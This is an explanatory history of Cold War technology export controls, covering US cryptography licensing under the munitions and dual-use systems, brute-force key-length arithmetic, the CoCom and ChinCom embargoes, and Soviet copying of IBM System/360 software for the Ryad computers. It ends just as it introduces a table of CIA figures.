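# Cryptography as munitions and the CoCom embargo: two precedents for state control of technology

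## How export controls work and what a cipher key is

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. Many governments have such rules, and two of the longest-running sets began early in the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated a technology embargo against the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris called CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1954 to 1996, the United States also licensed exports of cryptography, the techniques for keeping messages secret, under the law it used for weapons. Since 2022, people arguing over exports of AI chips and models have drawn on both histories. To follow either history, readers need to know what a licence does, and the history of cryptography controls also requires a little arithmetic.

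### Licences and the reasons for them

Before 1940 the United States had no legal means of controlling peacetime exports of military value. According to the National Academies Press' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 study of the system, American firms could sell almost anything to Germany, Italy or Japan until shortly before the fighting started, and Japan's military industry seems to have benefited considerably from American technology and materials. In July 1940 Congress gave the President power to stop such sales. It intended the power to last two years but kept extending it. By 1949 the likely enemy was the Soviet Union, and the Export Control Act of that year carried the wartime system into peacetime. In the debate over the act, speakers recalled that Japan had used American goods against Americans.

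NATO members soon had another reason to restrict exports. The alliance gave up the idea of outproducing the Soviets and relied on better weapons to offset their larger forces, so its lead in technology became worth protecting in its own right. Governments also use export controls to show displeasure with another state's conduct or to keep scarce goods at home.

The export controls on cryptography had a narrower purpose. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, identified two aims. One was to delay the spread of strong ciphers, because American intelligence agencies read foreign communications. The other was to monitor the industry, since any company that wanted to export had to show the government how its product worked. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually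 lose access and wanted to delay that loss, so it is fairer to judge the controls by how long they delayed the spread of strong ciphers than by whether they prevented it.

Under the American rules for civilian goods in the 1980s, a "general licence" let exporters ship certain products without applying, as long as the shipment met published conditions. More sensitive goods needed a "validated licence", which the exporter had to request. A typical validated licence covered a stated quantity for a single recipient over two years, though a trusted company could get a distribution licence and ship unlimited quantities to approved dealers. Foreign buyers often needed the US government's permission to resell an American product to a third country. Anyone who wilfully broke these rules risked ten years in prison.

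### The munitions track and the dual-use track

The United States runs two export licensing systems. The State Department licenses items on the Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and keeps the Commerce Control List. The two systems differed so much that a product's success abroad could depend on which list it was on. The table follows the National Research Council's 1996 comparison.

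| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State Department | Commerce Department |
| What puts an item on the list | It is "inherently military in character"; broad categories | Its measured performance |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high likelihood of diversion to a forbidden country |
| Time limit | None | 120 days |
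| Foreign availability (whether the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere) | State may consider it or not | Commerce must consider it by law |
| Judicial review of a licensing decision | No | Yes |

The military test in the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1992) was broad enough to count an item as a munition even if civilians also used it, and the buyer's intended use made no difference. When officials doubted which list covered a product, the State Department decided through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction, after consulting Commerce and Defense. For cryptography, it also relied on advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which had a direct interest in the answer because it intercepts foreign communications.

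With most goods, officials could find a workable line between military and civilian. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) gives the example of the Boeing 707, an airliner whose military versions served as tankers and spy planes. The government let Boeing sell the airliner abroad and judged each sale by the aircraft's equipment and the buyer. Ciphers have no such line, because encryption on an office computer works the same way for a general as for a banker, and a system secure enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is secure enough for a top-secret message.

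Diffie and Landau explain that munitions status hurt commercial sellers in two ways. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a customer would wait. The seller also had to name the final customer, which a company selling through layers of dealers often could not do. The Commerce Department, by contrast, reviewed a product once and then largely left it alone. The State Department's broad discretion also caused problems. In one case that the National Research Council heard about, an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

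Later critics cared most about foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer could get the same product from another country. If a Swiss or Japanese company will sell it, refusing a licence loses the American seller a customer and barely hinders the buyer. Congress first recommended weighing foreign availability in 1969, and only for dual-use goods. The munitions law had no equivalent requirement, so the State Department could refuse a licence even when the buyer could easily get the product elsewhere.

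The National Research Council also records that the 1949 act had largely exempted the making of dual-use rules, including the choice of what went on the list, from public comment and review by the courts. The last row of the table concerns individual licences, so it may make the dual-use track look more open to challenge than it was.

The council's study dates the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the Munitions List, to 1949, but that is the year of the Export Control Act, which covered dual-use goods. The arms law dates from 30 June 1976, when Congress repealed the earlier provision on arms exports, section 414 of the Mutual Security Act of 1954, as the repeal note in the U.S. Code's *22 USC 1934* shows. That older law governed cryptography for its first two decades as a munition.

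### When the export is knowledge

A manufacturing method can leave a country in a conversation, which customs officers cannot inspect as they would a crate. A country that wants to keep the method to itself therefore has to decide what counts as an "export" when only an idea crosses the border.

The arms regulations controlled information under the term "technical data". In the 1992 text, the Department of State defined this as information in any form, including blueprints and instructions, directly related to the design, production, repair or use of a defence article. The definition excluded general principles of science and mathematics "commonly taught in academia". Published material that anyone could find in a bookshop or public library had a separate category, the public domain. Sending technical data abroad was an export, and so was disclosing it to a foreigner anywhere, including inside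 the United States. An engineer who knew technical data could go on holiday abroad without exporting it, as long as they did not disclose it.

The Commerce Department took a similar view of civilian technology. Letting a foreign visitor inspect controlled equipment, or explaining it to them, could count as an export. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994) made this explicit in the dual-use rules. Releasing technical data or source code to a foreign national "is deemed an export" to that person's home country, and such a release is now usually called a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or people granted asylum.

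*The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), a report by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, explains the rule's reasoning: someone who learns a thing in the United States can readily take it home. The rule mostly affects employers. A chip company that hires an engineer from abroad may need an export licence before it shows the new employee a design, even though neither will leave the building. The Commerce Department processed 1,056 such applications in the 2007 fiscal year and refused fewer than one in a hundred. The committee, which advised the Secretary of Commerce, thought the rule obsolete and wanted strict controls on a few very sensitive technologies instead. It also observed that no other member of the multilateral control regimes had a similar rule. The rule remains in federal regulations at *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*.

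Software has features of both goods and knowledge. Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and another program translates it into object code, which a computer can run but a person can hardly follow. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, presumably because using a finished program teaches little about how to build one. The State Department made the same distinction for encryption. According to the National Research Council, when the department moved a software product to the Commerce list, it usually moved only the object code and kept the source code on the Munitions List, because source code is easier to modify. A customer with the source code can replace a weak cipher with a strong one, while a customer with only the object code gets the cipher at whatever strength the seller built in.

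Export controls classed an algorithm written in words or formulas as technical data and the same algorithm written as a program as a product, which fell under somewhat different rules. Professors could not always tell whether they needed permission to teach a cryptography course that included foreign students. Officials seldom enforced the rules in such cases, but few people could be sure of that in advance.

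### Keys and brute-force search

Encryption uses a method called a cipher to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many people may know how a given cipher works, so the secrecy has to depend on the key, a string of ones and zeros (bits) that the cipher mixes with the message.

In a symmetric cipher, the sender and the receiver use the same key. They must share it safely beforehand, which an army can do by courier but which is impractical for a shop and a customer who have never met. Public-key cryptography, which academic researchers published in the 1970s, avoids this problem. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Most software uses the public key to send a new symmetric key, then encrypts the message with the symmetric cipher,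 which is faster. Public-key methods also make digital signatures possible, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The munitions controls applied mainly to products that keep messages secret. From 1990, the Commerce Department handled products that could only verify a sender or a message.

An eavesdropper who knows the cipher but lacks the key can simply try every key until readable text comes out. This is a brute-force search. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an eavesdropper who tries *r* keys per second needs at most

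*T* = 2ⁿ / *r* seconds

and on average about half that. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed a single $83,000 graphics computer at a message with a 40-bit key, the length that American companies could then export easily. The machine tried about 830,000 keys a second. There are 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion, so the full search would have taken some 1.3 million seconds, a little over 15 days. The student found the key in eight.

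Each extra bit doubles the work. The same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard of 1977. But the search can be split among machines, so a thousand such computers would need under three years for the 56-bit key and 22 minutes for the 40-bit one. Longer keys add almost no work for the user. A legal cap on key length in effect limits what an eavesdropper has to spend, and that sum falls as computers get faster.

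The formula gives the most protection a key can offer, and many products offer less. It holds only if the cipher has no shortcut, as Diffie and Landau point out, and users pick their keys from the whole range. The National Research Council looked at a Danish product built on the 56-bit standard that asked the user to type an eight-character key. A user who typed only lower-case letters was choosing among 26⁸ keys, about 209 billion, and the student's computer could have tried them all in three days.

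Public keys have to be far longer than symmetric keys to give the same protection. Instead of trying every key, an attacker works on the mathematical problem that links a public key to its private key, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. The American export terms of 1992 allowed 40-bit symmetric keys and 512-bit public keys, both of which were weak.

### Copying a machine and copying a program

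Suppose a factory in an embargoed country smuggles in a controlled machine tool, such as a computer-guided mill for cutting metal. To get a second mill, it must smuggle again or build one, and it wanted the import because it lacked the steel, precision parts and skilled people to build its own. The mill will also wear out and need spare parts. Each shipment the authorities stop therefore denies the buyer something, even if others get through.

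A program is different because a second copy costs almost nothing and is exactly as good as the first. The National Research Council noted that a disk holding encryption software looks like any other disk, that the same software can cross a border by telephone line, and that a single copy abroad can be used to make an unlimited number of others. Export controls that stop 99 out of 100 mills leave the buyer with one mill, but if they stop 99 out of 100 copies of a program, the buyer may still end up with as many copies as they like, only a little later. The council thought governments could control encryption built into hardware about as well as they controlled ordinary arms.

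Export controls on software could still have an effect even though programs could be copied freely. A pirated program comes without the maker's fixes and support, and the council judged that large companies would be unlikely to rely on software without a reputable seller. Most of the encryption available on the internet in 1996 also came as separate tools, which were less convenient than encryption built into programs people already used. Pressure on the big American vendors could therefore slow the everyday use of encryption long after anyone determined to have it could get it. A copied program also needs a computer to run on, which someone has to manufacture.

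## The founding of CoCom and how its embargo worked, 1949 to 1969

American licensing alone could not keep much from the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, because Soviet buyers could order many of the same machines from Western Europe. American officials therefore sought partners before Congress passed the Export Control Act of 1949, which bound American exporters but not British or French ones. According to *The Consultative Group* (1955), a then-secret Department of Commerce staff study, the National Security Council decided in December 1947 to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc of goods that were scarce in the United States or would add to the bloc's military strength. In March 1948 the cabinet decided to seek similar controls from Western Europe and Canada.

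American officials wanted to keep the goods on one list, 1A, from the Soviet bloc altogether and to limit the supply of those on another, 1B. Siegbert (1949), deputy head of the London mission for the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe, reported by secret telegram that by January 1949 the British had a draft covering 101 of the 161 items on 1A. That month officials from Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland met in Paris to compare views. They met without the Americans because the British and French expected the others to talk more freely. The governments generally feared that the bloc would take the controls as a declaration of economic war, and they wanted to act quietly. The Italian delegate, whose country had signed a commercial treaty in Moscow the month before, was almost inaudible. Polish negotiators already knew about the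 list and had practically asked the British for a copy.

Britain and France then drew up a joint list, much shorter than the American ones. By mid-1949 officials saw that bargaining with one country at a time would not be enough. The governments formed a Consultative Group in October and agreed on their first common embargo list on 22 November, according to the *List of Export Control Lists* (1956), an internal American index. CoCom followed as the group's permanent working committee. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) dates the start of its work to 1 January 1950, while the two documents from the 1950s put its creation later that month and its first meeting in February.

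### A committee without a treaty

CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, doubted that the members had ever written down their basic agreement. Raanan (1991), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, found that they recorded their procedures as footnotes to the control lists. No member had a legal duty to attend or to follow a decision, and the committee had no power to punish anyone. Each government applied the agreed controls through its own licensing law, and a firm that broke them faced punishment only in its own country's courts.

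The members had reason to keep CoCom informal, because several governments doubted that a peacetime embargo was legal and some expected criticism from the left at home. On 25 April 1950 a British member of parliament asked whether Britain and the United States had reached any agreement on what could go to the Soviet Union. According to Hansard (1950), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister answered no and added that security controls were for the British government to decide, though it kept in close touch with its partners. CoCom had by then been meeting for at least two months, so the answer was defensible only because nothing the members had agreed was binding.

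CoCom's founding members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined in early 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Raanan writes that the 1950 group joined in 1952 and 1953. The earlier date is more likely, since Canada attended the January 1950 meeting that decided to invite West Germany. These fifteen countries included every NATO member at the time except Iceland. Sweden and Switzerland, the main alternative suppliers, stayed outside to protect their neutrality. Both cooperated with CoCom informally and somewhat unpredictably, and tried to avoid any sale that would cause a serious quarrel with its members.

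Ministers or their representatives were supposed to set policy in the Consultative Group, leaving the details to CoCom's diplomats and technical specialists in Paris. In time the group stopped meeting, and CoCom set policy as well. Members shared the work unevenly. The Department of Commerce complained in 1955 that the United States submitted most of the proposals and supplied much of the technical and intelligence support. Most other governments, it said, kept no comparable delegation and took part mainly when their own interests were at stake.

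### What the lists covered

CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Members argued mainly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as machine tools, jet engines and, later, computers.

CoCom sorted industrial goods into three lists. Members agreed not to sell anything on International List I to the Soviet bloc unless the committee granted an exception, a one-time permission for a particular sale. They could sell goods on List II up to a set value or number of units, and needed an exception to sell more. They could sell List III goods without an exception, but had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale to CoCom.

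The lists were secret, but outsiders could work out much of their contents. In October 1954 Britain issued an unclassified list that matched Lists I and II. The published American list marked the items that only the United States controlled, so a reader could remove those and see roughly what CoCom embargoed.

Deciding what belonged on the lists was harder. The Foreign Operations Administration's *East-West Trade Trends* (1954), a report to Congress from the agency that ran American foreign aid, defined strategic goods as those that would contribute significantly to the bloc's "warmaking power". It observed that few people would have trouble classifying cobalt as strategic and butter as non-strategic. Steel mills were less clear-cut, because they could supply either tank factories or tractor factories. American officials wanted to hold back goods that supported the heavy industry behind the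 Soviet military, while most allies would accept controls only on goods of direct military importance. Members could therefore agree on the wording of a rule and still disagree about whether it covered a particular piece of equipment, such as a rolling mill.

A ban on direct sales was also easy to evade, since a buyer could order the goods through a friendly country and have them sent on. CoCom's main safeguard against this was an import certificate. Before a British company shipped a listed machine to Italy, for example, the Italian government would certify that the machine would enter Italy and fall under Italian export controls, and later verify the delivery. Austria, Yugoslavia and Hong Kong, which were not members, adopted all or part of the system. Hughes (1954), the American special representative in Europe, reported to Washington that Turkey, a member, was still studying it in April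 1954.

### Unanimity and the path of an exception request

CoCom made every decision unanimously. *Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) explains that in practice this meant nobody objected, so a member with doubts could keep quiet. To add an item to the embargo list, the United States had to persuade every other member, so the most reluctant government determined how far the list could grow. The strictest government, usually the American one, could also block the removal of an item or the approval of a single sale.

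The Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 account of how exception requests were handled is the most detailed. If a French firm wanted to sell a Polish factory an electronic instrument on List I, it applied to the French government, which submitted the case to CoCom for review by every other member government. In Washington, the request went to the State Department's Office of East-West Trade and then to a working group of officials from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. They considered what the instrument could do, who would use it and for what, and whether Poland could buy an equivalent from outside CoCom. If the group could not agree, the case went to deputy assistant secretaries and then, if necessary, to assistant secretaries.

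CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days. If none came, the committee postponed the case for two weeks, and after that the country making the request could allow further extensions a week at a time. The delegates met weekly in Paris and reported whether their governments approved the sale, approved part of it or refused it. A single refusal blocked the sale. If the French firm had bought the instrument from the United States under a validated licence, it also needed a new American licence to resell it, whatever CoCom decided.

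A government could still go ahead with a sale after a refusal by declaring a "national interest exception". Members did this only about a dozen times in CoCom's first thirty years. More often, a government with a difficult case avoided the committee, either by deciding that it did not need to submit the sale or by settling the matter privately with the other governments. The small number of open breaches is therefore weak evidence that members followed the rules.

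The Americans found the unanimity rule slow but wanted to keep it. According to the Department of Commerce, they approached reluctant governments one by one, sometimes at the highest level, and tried to isolate an objector so that it faced the judgment of all the other members. This worked in a number of cases but not all. The department still thought the rule indispensable because it protected every member's sovereign rights, including those of the United States. No government would have joined a body with no treaty if the others could outvote it on its own trade.

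### The Battle Act

American officials disagreed about how hard to push their allies. In the summer of 1950 the State Department held up a licence to send ball-bearing machinery to Italy, out of concern that Italian bearings would end up in the Soviet bloc, but approved similar machinery for Britain. Bruce (1950), the American ambassador in Paris, protested that Britain was leading the opposition to American policy in CoCom while Italy was cooperating fully. More broadly, he argued that threats to withhold goods would weaken or destroy the American message to allies that the embargo was voluntary and their views carried equal weight.

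The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act after Representative Battle of Alabama, barred American military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly allowed embargoed goods to go to the Soviet bloc. The act allowed no exception for arms and atomic materials, but for other goods the President could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly damage American security.

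Presidents used that waiver whenever the question arose, and no country ever lost its aid. In August 1953 President Eisenhower continued aid to France, West Germany, Norway and Britain, though all four had let embargoed goods through. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom's exception procedure helped the President justify continuing the aid, because he could point out that CoCom, with American agreement, had approved the sale.

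The amounts were small. According to the Foreign Operations Administration, aided countries knowingly let through about $15 million of embargoed goods in 1952 and 1953, compared with $2.7 billion in total exports from non-communist countries to the bloc. Nearly three quarters of the $15 million fulfilled contracts made before the act's lists took effect, which leaves about $4 million in new business. The threat of losing aid, or of having sales described in a report to Congress, may have deterred others. But the figure counts only what governments admitted to permitting, and the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the penalty went unused because allies complied or because Washington wanted to avoid a confrontation. Cutting off aid to Britain or France over a few million dollars of machinery would certainly have harmed the alliance more than the machinery was worth.

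Aid gave the United States most of its leverage in the early years. In 1949 Western Europe received about $6.3 billion in American aid, while its imports from and exports to Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. That trade did not exceed the aid until 1955, when trade was about $2.5 billion and aid about $2 billion. By then most of the aid was military. Economic aid alone had fallen below the eastern trade in 1952, so companies and finance ministries felt the change sooner than the totals suggest. As the aid shrank, Washington had less to withhold, and CoCom depended more on members finding the embargo useful for their own reasons.

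### The stricter embargo on China

After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the Western allies restricted trade with it more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. The United States banned nearly all its trade with China and North Korea. In May 1951 the United Nations called for an embargo on broad categories of goods, and in July Britain drew up a detailed list that the CoCom members informally accepted. The list covered everything on Lists I and II, most of List III and 35 further categories. European companies could therefore sell some goods to the Soviet Union but not to China, a gap that officials called the China differential.

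In the autumn of 1952 the members set up a China Committee, ChinCom, to run these controls. Its permanent members were the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan. According to the committee's *International China Embargo List* (1953), by November 1953 ChinCom's special list applied in addition to all three international lists. Much trade continued in goods that the lists did not cover. In 1953 non-communist countries sold China about $270 million worth of goods and bought about $425 million worth from it.

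The gap was hard to defend, because China could buy through its allies. When CoCom relaxed its controls on Eastern Europe in 1954 but not those on China, Japan objected that the change favoured its competitors. Western European firms gained customers in Eastern Europe, and some of their goods went on from there to China. Japan, whose natural market was China, gained little. The Department of Commerce noted in 1955 that Japan was making the most of exceptions and loopholes, and it predicted that US allies would jointly press for looser controls once tensions in Asia eased.

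Britain pressed hardest to end the China differential, and after bitter arguments the members dropped it in 1957. ChinCom stopped working as a separate body, and CoCom applied the same controls to China as to the Soviet Union. The United States kept its own embargo on China. British sales to China remained modest even without the differential, which suggests that the controls had not been the main obstacle.

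### Why the embargo list grew and shrank

CoCom never published the results of its list reviews. The researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the length of the embargo list from national lists and private interviews, and the Office of Technology Assessment printed their estimates.

| Date of list | Items under embargo | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | first list |
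| November 1951 | 270 | up 184 |
| January 1952 | 285 | up 15 |
| March 1954 | 265 | down 20 |
| August 1954 | 170 | down 95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | up 11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | down 63 |
| August 1965 | 161 | up 43 |
| September 1969 | 156 | down 5 |

The number of items on the list more than tripled in a little over two years, mainly because of the Korean War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for present-day controls, describes how American officials responded to the outbreak of war by trying to weaken the whole Soviet war economy, and pressed their allies to widen the controls to match. An item could be a narrow product or a broad class of goods, so the counts are a better guide to whether the controls were expanding than to how much they restricted.

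The Korean armistice of July 1953 removed the most urgent argument for a long list. Western European factories had also recovered and were producing more than they could easily sell. Their governments wanted eastern customers, and resented being asked to give them up while American tariffs kept their goods out of the United States. In Washington, officials reviewing the policy that year concluded that adding more items was achieving less and less, and that better enforcement would achieve more. In the first half of 1954 the members reviewed all the lists for the Soviet bloc in Europe. They cut the embargo list by about a third, the quantity list from about 90 items to 20, and the watch list from about 100 to 60, but left the controls on arms and atomic materials unchanged. Some items, including ships and metal rolling mills, were still in dispute a year later.

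A review in 1958 cut the embargo list by another third. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the reductions of these years partly to easier relations with the Soviet Union and partly to European pressure to define strategic goods as narrowly as possible. After that, most reviews were technical. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on one review meeting, the members removed five items from a list of about 120 and added five. They redefined or kept 44 others and failed to agree on five more, all in electronics.

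By 1965, however, the list was more than a third longer than in July 1958. During the 1960s the members accepted American proposals to control integrated circuits and computers. In return, according to Raanan, the United States agreed to drop many items of military technology that the Soviet Union had already acquired. American companies led the industry that the new controls affected most, so they increasingly needed exceptions themselves. The exceptions CoCom approved in 1969 were worth only $19 million, a small fraction of what it approved in the following decade.

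## Computer sales and Soviet copying of IBM software, 1967 to 1979

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the rise. The committee approved 4,423 requests from 1971 to 1975, including 1,646 in 1975, and then roughly 900 to 1,000 a year until 1978. It refused only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977.

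The United States made about half of the requests, mainly because American companies led in computers. It also objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977. Approved computer sales rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. The study gives the computer share for 1977 as 63%, but its own totals give 79%. According to Time's *Soviet Union*, the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers in 1975, for about $5 million each, to handle bookings on international flights.

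### Why computers were hard to control

A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so a machine that handles airline bookings can also track military supplies. The Soviet armed forces had special computers for jobs such as guiding missiles, but according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), they had always used ordinary civilian models for command, logistics and monitoring spacecraft. Officials deciding on a sale could therefore infer little about a computer's intended use from its type, and had to rely on what the buyer promised to do with it.

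Computers also improved faster than CoCom revised its lists. The members defined controlled goods by technical specifications, which they reviewed only every three or four years. A speed threshold that covered only advanced machines at one review could easily cover routine office equipment by the next, and each sale of that equipment then needed an exception.

A presidential task force found that getting CoCom to approve an exception added an average of 40 days to most American export cases, and other members' requests could wait even longer in Washington. Some foreign officials and businessmen suspected that the Americans were holding up competitors on purpose. French officials complained that members would block a rival's product until their own industries could make one. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet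 news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but a French firm got the contract.

### The decision to follow IBM

Soviet planners did not want to depend on such purchases. In the mid-1960s they had 26 institutes and design offices developing computers and related equipment and more than 30 plants building them, but programs and disk drives made for one model would not work with another. Users often altered their machines, so even two computers of the same model could be incompatible. In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet economic plan for 1966 called for a similar family, which the planners named Ryad ("row"). Its later official name was ES, for Unified System.

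On 27 January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended that Ryad follow IBM's design, so that the new machines could use existing programs. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by the project's later chief designer Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, Dorodnitsyn reported in 1969 that the Soviet stock of software was at about the American level of 1960, and that standard programs for industry and administration hardly existed. The review also reports that in tests at the Institute of Applied Mathematics, IBM's programs took up between a third and two thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on the leading Soviet machines.

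There were also practical reasons to choose IBM's architecture. Levin, the project's deputy chief designer, recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that translated IBM manuals were on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops. Several Western manufacturers had already built successful products on the same architecture, which made it a safe choice for officials who had to answer for the result.

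Sergei Lebedev, designer of the BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the day, doubted the value of compatibility. He expected large and small machines to do different work, so nobody would need to move programs between them. Another designer, Bashir Rameev, had built the Ural series, the closest the Soviet Union had come to a family of computers, but its models were only partly compatible and the fastest performed about 100,000 operations a second.

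By 1969 Rameev was a deputy chief designer of Ryad, and he argued for a European model instead. The British company ICL and the German company Siemens made computers under licence from RCA, an American competitor of IBM. Rameev pointed out that their machines were easier to obtain and that both companies were willing to help. Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had started Ryad, agreed. Their opponents replied that IBM's software was more advanced and that they could get it despite the embargo. They also had two years of work and a set of international agreements to protect. The government failed to find the foreign currency for a British or German licence. In December 1969 the minister for the radio industry confirmed the IBM design, and Rameev and Sulim both left the project.

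Sulim later said that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) quotes the remark as a verdict on the decision to give up domestic designs, but Sulim had wanted the European design in 1969, so he may have meant the rejection of that design. Cappiello also argues that Western policy prompted the Soviet choice. In 1967 the United States began to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe, and within months the Soviet government turned from domestic research to foreign machines and licences. The timing gives this argument some support, but Soviet interest in IBM was older. *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* (Holland, 1974) reported that about ten years earlier a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked a plan for a family of computers modelled on the System/360.

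### What compatibility made usable

A processor's instruction set is the fixed set of elementary operations it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, each with a numeric code. Object code consists largely of these codes, so a program written for a System/360 should run on any machine that responds to them in the same way, even if its circuits are different. IBM called these outward rules the computer's architecture. It had to publish them because its customers' programmers needed them, and according to Levin, patents did not cover them.

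The Ryad designers adopted the whole instruction set and IBM's data formats. They also had to adopt the eight-bit byte, which the System/360 used to store a character. Soviet computers used six or seven bits per character, so they could not easily exchange data with IBM equipment. Six bits can represent 64 different characters, while eight can represent 256.

How much copying helped the Soviets depended on the software. The most detailed technical account is the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). Many System/360 models carried out each instruction through a microprogram, a stored sequence of smaller steps that directed signals inside the processor. IBM had written its microprograms for its own circuits, and Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so the microprograms were practically useless to the Ryad engineers, who had to write their own. There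 is some evidence that they first tried IBM's versions in the ES-1020, the earliest Soviet Ryad model, and that this caused its initial failures.

Operating systems transferred much better. An operating system is the software that starts other programs and manages memory, disks and printers. The two Soviet ones, DOS ES and OS ES, had all the major features of IBM's DOS/360 and OS/360. An East German computer, the ES-1040, even ran an unmodified copy of IBM's DOS. Other models were less exact copies, and Hungarian programmers failed to get an IBM program to run on an ES-1020.

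Application programs, which do the user's work, were plentiful in the West and easy to duplicate. Those written in languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL were the easiest to move between computers, because each computer has a translator that turns them into its own object code. But many IBM programs needed more memory or disk space than a Ryad had, and some were written for Western businesses.

### How Soviet programmers obtained and adapted the software

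Much of the material was openly available. IBM supplied a great deal of information about its software, and Soviet organisations that had legally bought IBM computers could join SHARE, a users' group whose members exchanged programs. Levin writes that dealers also looked for software to buy abroad. In 1970 Soviet programmers travelled to East Germany to work on an IBM computer, and in 1971 the Moscow institute in charge of Ryad started up its own second-hand System/360.

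The CIA dated Soviet access earlier, reporting in 1977 that the Soviet Union had secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360s in the mid to late 1960s and that East Germany had obtained at least major parts of one. Both accounts could be true, since several ministries were working on IBM designs separately. By 1968, one of them was already adapting IBM software for another series of computers. The CIA concluded in 1980 that IBM's technical information, both public and confidential, had helped the Ryad designers more than its hardware had.

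Adapting IBM's programs was harder than obtaining them. A group under the mathematician Mikhail Shura-Bura analysed DOS/360 to learn how it worked, and programmers then had to fit the software and its documentation to Ryad hardware, correcting many small mismatches. They left the commands and system messages in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them. Managers had trouble motivating young programmers to do such tedious work. Western experts judged that the Soviet Union and its partners took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them.

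The copying therefore saved less time than the planners had hoped, though it spared them the risk of designing something that did not work. It also gave Soviet users far more software than any domestic manufacturer had ever supplied with a computer. From 1973 the machines came with operating systems that could run several programs at once and with translators for the main Western programming languages. But Soviet programmers did not significantly improve what they had copied. The CIA thought this was partly because they did not fully understand the reasons for IBM's design choices.

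Levin rejects the common charge of "direct copying" as applied to the hardware. He uses almost the same words approvingly about the system software, which he says gave Soviet users advanced programming tools at once.

### Chips, disks and reliability

The hardware was harder to reproduce, even when the engineers had the design. Early descriptions of the ES-1020 and ES-1030 contained circuit diagrams identical to those of the 7400 series, a family of chips from the American company Texas Instruments. Soviet factories then had production problems, and the designers had to add a transistor to the circuits to keep them fast enough. American manufacturers could solve the same problem by treating selected parts of the chip with gold, which required more precise methods than Soviet factories had. In 1980 the CIA estimated that Soviet factories were five to seven years behind American ones in the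 relevant processes. Przhijalkovskiy rates the Soviet series at about half the quality of the American original and says that poor plastic in the casings made the chips fail often.

Polish engineers in Wrocław developed the ES-1032 outside the joint programme, using the same architecture but Texas Instruments chips. According to Przhijalkovskiy, its processor, memory and input-output channels fitted into one cabinet, whereas the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. It was nearly as fast as the ES-1033, needed little more than half the power and was ready two years earlier. The Polish engineers also used better circuit boards and memory, so the chips do not explain the whole difference. The Soviet Union did not import the machine, and its military authorities forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent.

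Disk drives were another weak point. Most Ryads built by 1977 had either Bulgarian drives that held 7.25 megabytes or imported Western ones that held 30. Dust and temperature changes disrupted the poorly built drives. Bulgaria bought large numbers of Western recording heads, which read and write the data, and bought some of them illegally. Soviet industry could not supply enough good magnetic coating, precision bearings or metal for the disks. The drive problems also limited the use of the copied software, because the larger operating system needed more memory and disk space than most customers had.

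The CIA's 1977 figures compare what the designers had planned with what users typically got.

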